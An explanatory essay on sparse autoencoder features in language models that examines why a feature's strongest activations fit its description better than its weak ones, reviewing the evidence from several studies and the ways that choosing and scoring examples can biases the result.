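# Why the strongest activations of a feature are easier to interpret than its weak ones

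## What a feature is and how its activation strength is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. A language model, for example, is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer, and uses these lists to predict the next token. Researchers try to split the lists into parts that a person can understand one at a time, and the parts they now use most are called features. A feature is a direction in the network's activity, and its activation at each token is a number, zero or positive, that measures how strongly the feature is present there.

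To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually read the inputs that activate it most. These tend to share an obvious theme, while inputs that activate it weakly tend to fit that theme less well. There are several competing explanations for this difference, and they are hard to tell apart without knowing what the activation measures and what researchers mean by "interpretable".

### Why single neurons are hard to read

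A neuron, which is one entry in one of the network's lists of numbers, is the obvious part to start from. A few neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a high value on that neuron doesn't show which of the four is present.

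One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then rebuild the original. In one example, a network had to represent five numbers in two dimensions. When all five were nonzero most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each was usually zero, it stored more than two. Overlapping directions cause interference, a false reading on one feature produced by others, but this does little harm if the features seldom occur together. Superposition never appeared in a purely linear network, only in networks with a step that sets negative outputs to zero and so filters out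 small errors. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much would carry over to real ones.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that is either on or off. Four contexts, A to D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. Partly for this reason, the group stopped trying to train networks with cleaner neurons and instead looked for more interpretable components in networks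 that were already trained.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activity from a few active features at a time. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activity at one token, a list of $n$ numbers. The autoencoder has $m$ features, normally with $m$ larger than $n$. An encoder computes the activations and a decoder uses them to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$:

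$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of $m$ activations, and $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The encoder's weight matrix $W_e$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and the decoder's weight matrix $W_d$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns. The biases $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned constants, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so activations are never negative. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of feature $i$, so the decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its activation.

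Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

$X$ is the set of training examples and $|X|$ is their number. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the $n$ entries. In the second, $\lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the activations at that token, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant, chosen by the researcher, that sets the penalty per unit of activation. Roughly speaking, a feature stays on at a token only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds, so most features are at zero most of the time. The loss doesn't measure meaning. If the features match concepts, they do so because that happens to be a way to rebuild the activity accurately with little total activation.

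An activation can be called strong only if it is measured in a fixed unit. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction longer to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding each direction at length one, so an activation of 5 means that the decoder adds five times that feature's direction to its output. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, get the same result by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction.

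The 2023 autoencoder that Bricken's group studied most closely had 4,096 features for 512 neurons. About eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The method has changed little since, though there are variants. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) drops the penalty and enforces sparsity directly, with 32 features per token. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the ReLU version to image patches, with 768 input numbers and 8,192 features.

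The activation has an exact meaning inside the autoencoder, but its relationship to the input is much less settled. Researchers tend to assume that a larger activation means more of the concept, or a clearer case of it. However, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) warns that magnitude is still poorly understood, and its default method does not use magnitude.

### Most nonzero activations are weak

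A hypothetical feature seems to represent lighthouses. In a sample of a million tokens, its activation is zero on 999,000. On the other 1,000, it ranges up to 10, as follows.

| Activation | Number of tokens | Deciles they fall in |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 520 | 1st to 6th |
| 1–2 | 210 | 6th to 8th |
| 2–3 | 110 | 8th and 9th |
| 3–4 | 60 | 9th |
| 4–5 | 38 | 10th |
| 5–6 | 24 | 10th |
| 6–7 | 16 | 10th |
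| 7–8 | 11 | 10th |
| 8–9 | 7 | 10th |
| 9–10 | 4 | 10th |

More than half of the nonzero activations are below a tenth of the maximum, and only 62 of the 1,000 are above half the maximum. A feature's top-activating examples are the inputs in a dataset that activate it most strongly, and researchers often display about twenty of them. For the lighthouse feature, all twenty would have activations above 7, a range that includes about 2% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

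The counts are made up, but the shape is typical. Some features instead have two separate humps in their distribution, one at weak activations and one at strong ones. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark, includes five of these among its 205 hand-picked features and classes them as statistical quirks. It notes that earlier work described such features as particularly high in quality.

Whether an activation counts as weak depends on the feature. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) found that maximum activations differ too widely for a fixed cutoff to make sense, because one feature might never reach it while another almost always exceeds it. The paper counts a feature as active only when its activation is at least 20% of its own maximum. This rule would discard 730 of the lighthouse feature's 1,000 tokens. A study that uses such a rule excludes most weak activations before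 the analysis begins, so its results don't cover them.

### Intervals and deciles

To compare strong and weak activations, researchers group them by strength in two ways. Activation intervals are bands of equal width between zero and the feature's maximum. Bricken and colleagues used eleven intervals; the table uses ten to keep the numbers round. Activation deciles are ten groups with equal numbers of nonzero activations, ordered by strength, so each decile of the lighthouse feature holds 100 tokens. Paulo and Belrose sample by decile.

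Equal intervals and deciles can place the same token very differently. A token with an activation of 3.2 is in the fourth of ten intervals, in the weaker half of the range, but its activation is higher than those of at least 840 of the 1,000 tokens, which puts it in the ninth decile. The top decile runs from 4 to 10 and covers six intervals, and more than a third of its tokens are below half the maximum. The five lowest deciles all fit inside the lowest interval.

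Results grouped by interval therefore cannot be plotted on the same axis as results grouped by decile. A study that samples evenly across intervals gives the four tokens above 9 as much weight as the 520 below 1, while one that samples evenly across deciles takes half of its examples from below 1 and rarely includes a token near the maximum. The first may show a steep fall in interpretability from the top group to the bottom and the second a gentle one, even if both measured the same feature and found the same interpretability at each activation strength.

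Another weakness of intervals is that their width depends on a single extreme value. If a larger sample included one token at 14, every interval would widen from 1 to 1.4, while the deciles would barely change. A token at 4.3 would move from the fifth interval to the fourth even though its activation was the same.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

A feature may count as interpretable if the examples that activate it visibly share a concept, even if no one has described that concept in words. Paulo and Belrose test for this with intruder detection, in which a judge sees five short texts, four that activate the feature and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. A judge who guesses at random is right 20% of the time. All four activating texts come from the same decile of activation strength, so the test can be run separately at each level of strength.

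Other researchers test whether a written description of a feature predicts its activations. Because there may be millions of features, they use a language model to write the descriptions and to score how well they predict, a method called automated interpretability. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. A language model receives 15 stretches of text, each 21 tokens long, with brackets around every token whose activation exceeds 1% of the feature's maximum, and writes a short description. It then receives that description and 14 new stretches without brackets, and lists those in which it predicts the feature will be active. These scores depend on the description as well as the feature, so a coherent feature with a poor description scores badly.

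Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. (Statisticians would call these precision and recall, and they use "specificity" for something else.) If 700 of the 1,000 tokens that activate the lighthouse feature concern lighthouses, and the sample holds 1,400 lighthouse tokens in all, specificity is 70% and sensitivity is 50%. If we count the feature as active only above 4, and 97 of the 100 tokens above that threshold concern lighthouses, specificity rises to 97% and sensitivity falls to about 7%.

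A feature's sensitivity is how reliably it activates on new texts similar to its activating examples, and it can be low even when the feature's description scores well. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write such texts for each feature and checked whether the feature activated. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

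Finally, a feature may be interpretable in the sense that its effect on the output makes sense. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The function that does the turning is softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. An active feature raises some logits and lowers others. A lighthouse feature, for example, should raise the logits of words like "beacon" and "keeper". Researchers can also test a feature's effects by forcing it on. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times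 its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A feature's effects can be easy to describe even when the inputs that activate it are not. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that makes a model produce words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description.

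The claim that strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones is usually about specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the activation falls within a given band of strength. Specificity suits the question because a researcher can compute it for each band. Sensitivity cannot be computed this way, because tokens where the concept is present but the feature is inactive have an activation of zero and belong to no band.

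Tests of whether examples share a concept can also be run on each band of activation strength, but their results can differ from those of tests against a description. If the weak activations of the lighthouse feature all fell on harbours, a judge who saw only those examples would find them coherent, but a judge who compared them with the description "lighthouses" would mark nearly all of them wrong. Some published scores combine several criteria. The 14-point rubric that Bricken and colleagues gave their human rater adds together the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how well the active tokens fit it, how well the effects on logits fit it, and how narrow it is. A reader can't tell from a low total alone which of these scored poorly.

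## The evidence that strong activations fit their description better

To measure how specific a feature is at each level of strength, a researcher has to know whether the concept is present at each token. For most concepts, that requires reading the text. Bricken and colleagues therefore started with four features whose concepts a short program can recognise: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as plain letters and digits. They acknowledged that they picked these four because they were easy to analyse, and gave text about fantasy games as an example of something a simple program would struggle to detect.

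For each of the four concepts they built a score that compares how likely a piece of text is in that context with how likely it is in the training data as a whole:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

Here $s$ is a token or a short string, and a positive score means that $s$ is more typical of the context than of the training data overall. The estimate for Arabic and Hebrew relies on Unicode, which gives each script its own blocks of characters. The DNA context is a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, and the base64 context is a random string of letters, digits, plus signs and slashes.

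### The Arabic script feature

Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use, accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. Bricken et al. split the active tokens by activation strength and found that the share in Arabic script rose from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. They used a fixed program to classify tokens as Arabic, so the difference doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the feature means.

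Most of the mismatches occur at weak activations. Of all the tokens on which the feature is active, 19% are not Arabic. Only 2% of the tokens with activations above 5 are not Arabic, so these make up at most 2% of all active tokens. At least 17 of the 19 percentage points, or nearly nine-tenths of the mismatches, therefore come from activations of 5 or below.

A specificity of 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training data. Suppose that, in a million tokens, 1,300 of them Arabic, the feature is barely active on 50 of the Arabic tokens and 150 of the others (these two counts are invented). Specificity in that band is 25%, even though only about one in 6,700 non-Arabic tokens activates the feature at that level. If Arabic made up a tenth of the text and the activation rates for Arabic and non-Arabic tokens were unchanged, specificity in the same band would be about 97%. So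 a feature for a rare concept can have much lower specificity at weak activations than a feature for a common one, even if both activate on unrelated tokens equally often. This makes specificity hard to compare across features, but comparing strong and weak activations of one feature is still valid.

Bricken and colleagues also weighted each token by its activation, so that one token at 6 counted as much as twelve tokens at 0.5. With this weighting, most of the feature's total activation falls on Arabic script. This is reassuring about the feature's overall contribution to the network, but it gives little information about the weak activations, because the weighting is designed to make them count for less.

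In a further experiment, the researchers set the feature to zero throughout passages from the strongest group and passages where the activation was about half as large, then checked which of the model's predictions became worse. In both groups, removing the feature hurt the predictions of Arabic tokens, especially where the feature had been more active. The only tokens the feature had made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The feature still does what its description suggests at half strength, so the doubtful activations are weaker than that.

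Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score was 0.74. Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from Arabic text the feature missed, not from its weak activations. In one set of random examples, the feature missed the Arabic prefix for "the" five times, and each time another Arabic feature was active in its place. The correlation doesn't separate these failures of sensitivity from failures of specificity, where the feature activates on text that isn't Arabic.

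### DNA, Hebrew and base64

The DNA feature seems to show the same decline, but this may be because the program that checked for DNA was strict. All ten of the randomly chosen examples above an activation of 6 were DNA sequences, while at lower activations the program often found no DNA where the feature was active. The program checked two or more tokens at a time, because a token such as CAT also appears in ordinary text, and it accepted only the four DNA letters.

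The researchers then read a grid of random examples at four levels of activation, one of which was zero. In all but two of the cases where the feature's activation and the program's label differed, the activation was correct. The program rejected one passage because it had a space between triplets, as in "TGG AGT". In another, the feature was active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins. That punctuation isn't DNA, but DNA should follow it, and the model predicted the next letters less well with the feature turned off.

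Most of the apparent decline for DNA therefore came from a fault in the test. It is difficult to say how much of the decline was real, because the researchers relied on their own reading of one grid of examples and didn't estimate a corrected specificity for each level.

The test also misjudges some strong activations of the Hebrew feature. Many of those it counts as mismatches are spaces and punctuation marks, which Unicode doesn't list among the Hebrew characters. The feature's weak activations do include real mismatches, especially text in other languages with their own scripts. The Arabic figures probably include some spaces and punctuation marks wrongly counted as mismatches too. But these errors can't explain all the Arabic mismatches, because a matching Arabic feature from a second network, trained from a different random starting point, was more specific for activations between 0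 and 1 on the same test.

Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples of the base64 feature from each level of activation. They judged the feature quite specific and reported no marked decline in specificity at weaker levels. Its correlation with the program's score is only 0.38, the lowest of the four, but they attributed this mostly to the program, which also accepts hexadecimal strings (the digits and the letters A to F). A different feature responds to those strings. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that a feature's weak activations are unspecific.

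The size of the effect varies even among four features chosen for their clarity. It is large for Arabic, visible for Hebrew, and small or absent for the other two once you read the examples.

### Scores for each activation interval

Hand-picked features can't show what is typical, so the same group also had a person score a wider set. They were worried that earlier work, including their own, had judged neurons mainly by their top-activating examples. Many polysemantic neurons seem to represent one concept in those examples but respond to several at lower activations.

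Of the 4,096 features, they first set aside 168 that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active less than once in a million. They then sampled evenly from the eleven activation intervals of the remaining features. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored the samples blind, judging each interval separately against the overall hypothesis that the feature suggested. He scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons.

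The median feature interval scored 12 on the 14-point rubric, and the group regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Within features, higher-activation intervals fitted the hypothesis better than lower-activation ones.

This is better evidence for a general pattern than the Arabic feature is, but it is limited in some ways. There was only one rater, and he scored an average of about two and a half of the eleven possible intervals per feature or neuron. That is too few to trace the decline within a single feature, but the scores do show a trend across many features.

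The rubric may also understate the decline, because part of the score depends on whether the feature's effects on the logits fit the hypothesis. In this analysis, those effects come from the feature's direction, which is the same at every strength, so an interval could still get those points even if its text fits the hypothesis poorly.

The sampling matters even more, because a median of 12 describes the typical interval rather than the typical activation. Since the lowest interval usually holds a large share of the tokens, a feature could score highly in ten of the eleven intervals while most of the tokens that activate it fit the description badly. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, writing that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

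They suggested that the cause might be that the autoencoder's features are "not quite right". If a learned direction is at a slight angle to the direction the network uses, the mismatch could cause inconsistent behaviour in the lower intervals.

They also had Anthropic's language model Claude write descriptions and use them to predict activations, with 540 predictions for each feature. Half of the examples came from across the intervals, so weak activations were a substantial part of the test. Claude predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons. But the test gives only one correlation for each feature, and a low value could come from errors at any activation strength.

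### Ratings of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A program that checks characters can't recognize a concept such as neuroscience, so when Templeton and colleagues moved to a much larger model, they used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, as the judge. It saw a description of the feature and a piece of text with the active token highlighted, and rated how well they matched from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Meaning |
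|---|---|
| 0 | The description has nothing to do with any part of the text, compared with ordinary text from the internet |
| 1 | The description is related to the text, but only vaguely, or not near the highlighted part |
| 2 | The description is loosely related to the highlighted part, or related to the text close to it |
| 3 | The description cleanly identifies the highlighted part |

Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features fit the feature's description, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. The four descriptions were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. For all four features, ratings were consistently high for strong activations and became lower and more mixed as the activation weakened.

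The weak activations were usually related to the feature's description. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge itself, and the weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature was strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Its weak activations included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A through-hole, like a tunnel, lets something pass from one side to the other, and Templeton's group counted examples like this as related concepts or generalisations of the feature.

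The Arabic test could not have shown this, because it only gives a yes or no. A weak activation on Hebrew text would count against the Arabic feature as much as one on an English recipe. With four grades, the rater can give partial credit to text that is close to the description. A weak activation may therefore fit the description less well and still be informative about the feature, perhaps because the description is narrower than the feature.

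There are reasons to be careful with this reading. The link between tunnels and through-holes is easy to see once someone has pointed it out, and a sympathetic reader could find a similar link between many pairs of things. The middle ratings also combine two failings. A feature could receive a 2 for being active in the wrong place, such as a few words before a mention of the bridge, or on the wrong subject, such as a different bridge. A drop from 3 to 2 doesn't show which failing became more common. Finally, the people who wrote the descriptions had looked at the top-activating examples, which gives strong activations an advantage.

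These features, too, were hand-picked. Templeton and colleagues chose them because their interpretations were straightforward enough for a language model to judge reliably, and said that they were not representative. That choice probably made the ratings of strong activations higher than they would be for an average feature. Its effect on the size of the decline is less clear, because a vague feature might have poor ratings at every strength, leaving less room for them to fall.

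The paper lists five possible causes without choosing among them:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present.
- The feature may be most active for central examples of the concept and weakly active for related ideas.
- The autoencoder may be unable to separate features as cleanly as researchers would like.
- Interference between features that are not quite at right angles may stop the model itself from activating them on exactly the right examples.
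- The description may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mainly at weak activations.

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same feature. The through-holes, for example, would fit the second, and also the fifth, because a broader description of the transit feature might have covered them.

### How general the pattern is

The decline appears in a one-layer model with 512 neurons and in a production model, and it appears whether a program, a person or another language model does the scoring. This is good evidence that the decline isn't specific to one network or one scoring method. The evidence on typical features is weaker, because it comes mainly from the 412 interval scores, and the most detailed results all come from features that researchers selected.

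*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives another selected example. It counts which tokens fall in each range of one feature's activation. Most are apostrophes, and the proportion is greater at higher activations. The paper describes the feature as activating only on apostrophes, which is fair for the strong activations but slightly exaggerated for the weak ones. The method works only for features that are active on a small set of tokens, so it could not have been used on the Golden Gate Bridge feature or on a random sample of features.

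Templeton and colleagues did test randomly drawn features. They compared 100 features with 100 neurons, using descriptions and predictions by Claude 3 Opus, and separately applied the 0-to-3 rubric to random features and neurons. The features did better both times. But their conclusion about features and neurons leaves open how steeply a random feature's ratings fall as its activation weakens, which would be the most useful thing to measure for unselected features in a large model.

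Some later results look like replications but address a different question. *From What to How* (2025) compared components that a sparse autoencoder had found in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It measured how clear a theme each component's 20 most activating images had, and related this to several measures of how active the component was. Clarity was most closely related to the average activation on the top five images. It was less closely related to how often the component was active and to its average activation over the whole dataset, unless those two measures were put on a logarithmic scale.

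So components that reach high activations tend to have clearer top images. This difference between components would hold even if each component's clarity stayed the same at all strengths. Suppose one feature reaches 50 and is coherent throughout its range, while another never exceeds 5 and is incoherent throughout. If a researcher pooled their activations, the strong ones would look more interpretable than the weak ones, although neither feature becomes less coherent as its activation weakens. The interval scores largely avoid this problem because they measure each activation against the feature's own maximum.

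The older numbers also may not carry over directly to newer autoencoders, which are trained differently. Both Anthropic studies penalized total activation, which allows a feature to be very weakly active on many tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed fixing the number of active features instead, and trained such an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activity of GPT-4. Only the strongest features at a token are then active, which should remove many of the faintest activations, though a feature can still be active at a value far below its own maximum. If the faintest activations were also the ones that fit their descriptions worst, the fit should decline more gently in these autoencoders as activations weaken.

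Paulo and Belrose examined autoencoders of this newer type in 2025. But they tested each decile with intruder detection, which doesn't use a description, so their results can't show how well weak activations fit a feature's description.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later applied the same test outside language, to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. The paper sampled 150 features, kept the 141 that passed a screen for how densely they were active, and ran six trials in every decile that held enough examples, for a total of 24 to 54 trials per feature. On an ordinary significance test, 61 of the 141 features did better than chance. The paper used a stricter standard and called a feature interpretable only if the judge found the intruder at least half the time.

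They had sampled features with low to moderate frequency, because an earlier comparison had sampled frequently active features and found almost none that were clearly interpretable. Interpretability evidently depends on how often a feature is active as well as how strongly, and a study that sampled frequently active features might find little to interpret at any activation strength.

The Boltz-1 results are averages over the deciles, which can hide a difference between strong and weak activations. Suppose a feature has examples in seven deciles, and the judge is right 90% of the time in the top three but only at the chance rate of 20% in the other four. The average is 50%, which just meets the paper's standard for an interpretable feature. A feature on which the judge is right half the time in every decile has the same average, so both would count as interpretable, even though accuracy drops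 sharply for weaker activations only in the first.

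## How choosing and scoring examples can produce the difference

Researchers often write a feature's description, or have a language model write it, after reading only the top-activating examples, so the description should fit those examples best. Suppose the strongest examples of the lighthouse feature all come from travel guides, and the description is "lighthouses as tourist attractions". A shipping notice about a lighthouse, with an activation of 2, would count as a mismatch. But the feature could represent lighthouses equally well in both texts, and a wider range of examples might have produced a description that fits both.

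This can only explain the decline in studies where the description came from strong examples. Templeton and colleagues looked at the top examples before writing their descriptions. But Bricken and colleagues used 49 examples from different levels of activation to generate theirs, according to a July 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI.

The strong examples must also share something that the weak ones lack. If travel guides and shipping notices were equally common at every strength, a description based on the strong examples would fit the weak ones just as well. If the choice of examples explained the whole decline, a description based on examples of every strength would fit all of them equally well, which researchers can test.

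### Descriptions based on weak as well as strong examples

Paulo and colleagues ran this test on more than 500 of the about 131,000 features in an autoencoder trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 short texts and wrote a description. The texts were either those that activate the feature most strongly, a random sample of all those that activate it, or a sample spread evenly across levels of activation. They then tested every description the same way, on 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each decile of activation, and 100 that don't.

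They scored the descriptions in several ways. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. The embedding score measures how well a small model can separate activating texts from the others by their similarity to the description. On all three, 0.5 is about what guessing would give. These are the median scores:

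| Texts used to write the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Even sample across levels of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Descriptions based on the strongest texts did slightly worse on fuzzing and detection, and slightly better on the embedding score. These differences are small compared with the differences between features. With descriptions from the strongest texts, fuzzing scores for the middle half of the features ranged from 0.64 to 0.83.

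Descriptions from the strongest texts were better at ruling out texts where the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the texts where it was active, especially in the weakest activation deciles. The broader descriptions also became less accurate in those deciles, though the drop was smaller. So the choice of examples makes the decline steeper but doesn't seem to cause all of it. Paulo and colleagues plotted these results without giving numbers for each decile, which makes it hard to say how much of the decline comes from the choice of examples.

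Even the broader descriptions may have favoured the strong examples. The researchers showed Llama how strongly each marked token activated the feature and described that strength as the token's importance. They also said that it didn't need to mention uninformative examples, so Llama could reasonably have ignored the weak ones. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the median fuzzing and detection scores by only 0.01, but this comparison didn't separate the deciles, so it can't rule out an effect on the weakest.

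A narrow description can make a feature's weak activations look less interpretable than they are. Llama described one feature, based on its top examples, as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Its description based on a sample of the whole activation range also included zones, cushions, and words such as "buff" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. The broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one.

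But "Buffy" and "buffer" are unrelated in meaning. The broader description scores well partly because it lists several things, and the top examples still have a clearer common theme than examples from the full range of activations. Adding items to a description can remove mismatches without showing that the weak activations belong to the same concept.

For another feature, the broader sample made the description much worse. From the top examples, Llama described the feature as text about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. From the broader sample, it wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. On 200 texts, a detection score of 0.89 means about 22 mistakes. Even if all 22 were among the 50 texts from the five weakest deciles, the food description would still classify more than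 half of those 50 correctly. A description written from the top examples can therefore fit many weak activations, and a describer shown weak examples may miss a theme that most of them share.

EleutherAI had found a similar pattern in 2024 with autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Descriptions written from the top examples were too narrow, and those written from the whole range scored higher on weak activations. EleutherAI thought this made sense, because a description should score higher when the examples used to write it resemble those used to test it. A test made up only of strong examples would probably have favoured the narrow descriptions. The comparison therefore shows only which description is better for a given mix of activations.

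### Scores that hardly test weak activations

The usual way of scoring descriptions made their narrowness hard to notice. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read a description of a neuron and predict the neuron's activation at each token. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues describe the standard practice as testing the predictions on a mixture of top-activating texts and random ones.

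For a sparse feature, almost all the random texts have no activation. The lighthouse feature is active on one token in a thousand, so a random text of 32 tokens has at most a 3.2% chance of including an active token. The test therefore mainly checks whether the description distinguishes the strongest activations from zero. A description could be wrong about most activations in between, and its score would drop very little. Paulo and colleagues accept that relying on top examples introduces bias, but explain that researchers do it to get a steadier score from fewer texts, because predicting every activation costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing.

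Scoring a description on a mixture of top examples and random texts can fail to reveal that it is too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose all its top examples say "don't stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but it could score well because it fits all the top examples and the random texts are unlikely to include "won't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it could also score well because the random texts will seldom include "stop" in other contexts.

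Testing on every decile can reveal that the narrow description is too narrow, because some of the weaker examples should contain "won't stop". It can reveal that the broad description is too broad only if the inactive texts include near misses, such as "bus stop". Paulo and colleagues chose their inactive texts at random and acknowledge that this makes it impossible to tell whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. The random choice probably favored the broader descriptions in their comparison, so the advantage of sampling the whole range may be even smaller than it appears in the table.

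### Rating images across the whole range

People rating images face the same problem, and labelling enough images to avoid it is expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted to score descriptions of neurons in image-recognition networks by their correlation with activation across all 50,000 images in a dataset. Asking people whether the concept in one description was present in each image would cost about \$600. A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain hardly any examples of a rare concept.

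They therefore chose images that were likely to affect the correlation most. They used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to guess whether the concept was present, and sampled images with these probabilities:

$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\,p(x_i), \qquad q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's standardised activation on image $x_i$, $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's standardised guess about the concept, and $p$ gives every image the same probability. Oikarinen and colleagues then weighted each image by $p/q$, so an image four times as likely to be sampled as it would be under $p$ counted a quarter as much. This correction to the score is the main difference from the older practice of mixing top and random texts, which also uses strong activations more often than they occur.

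Oikarinen and colleagues also had to account for rater errors, which occurred about 23% of the time. These errors matter most for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 5% of images and two of three raters say they see it, Bayes' rule gives only about a 15% probability that it is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. If all three say they see it, the probability is about 66%. Oikarinen and colleagues used these probabilities instead of a majority vote, and in their main analysis they replaced the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

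Choosing images better cut the number needed by a factor of about 13, and using ratings better cut the number needed per image by a factor of about three. Together, these changes made the study roughly 40 times cheaper. For \$2,160, the group could test five ways of writing descriptions on 200 neurons, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image.

Linear Explanations scored best, with an average correlation of 0.21, and was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. CLIP-Dissect, an older method, scored 0.15. Two newer methods that use language models, MAIA and DnD, scored 0.11 and 0.10. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two did poorly because they concentrate on strong activations and so produce descriptions that are too specific, though the quality of their descriptions also varied more.

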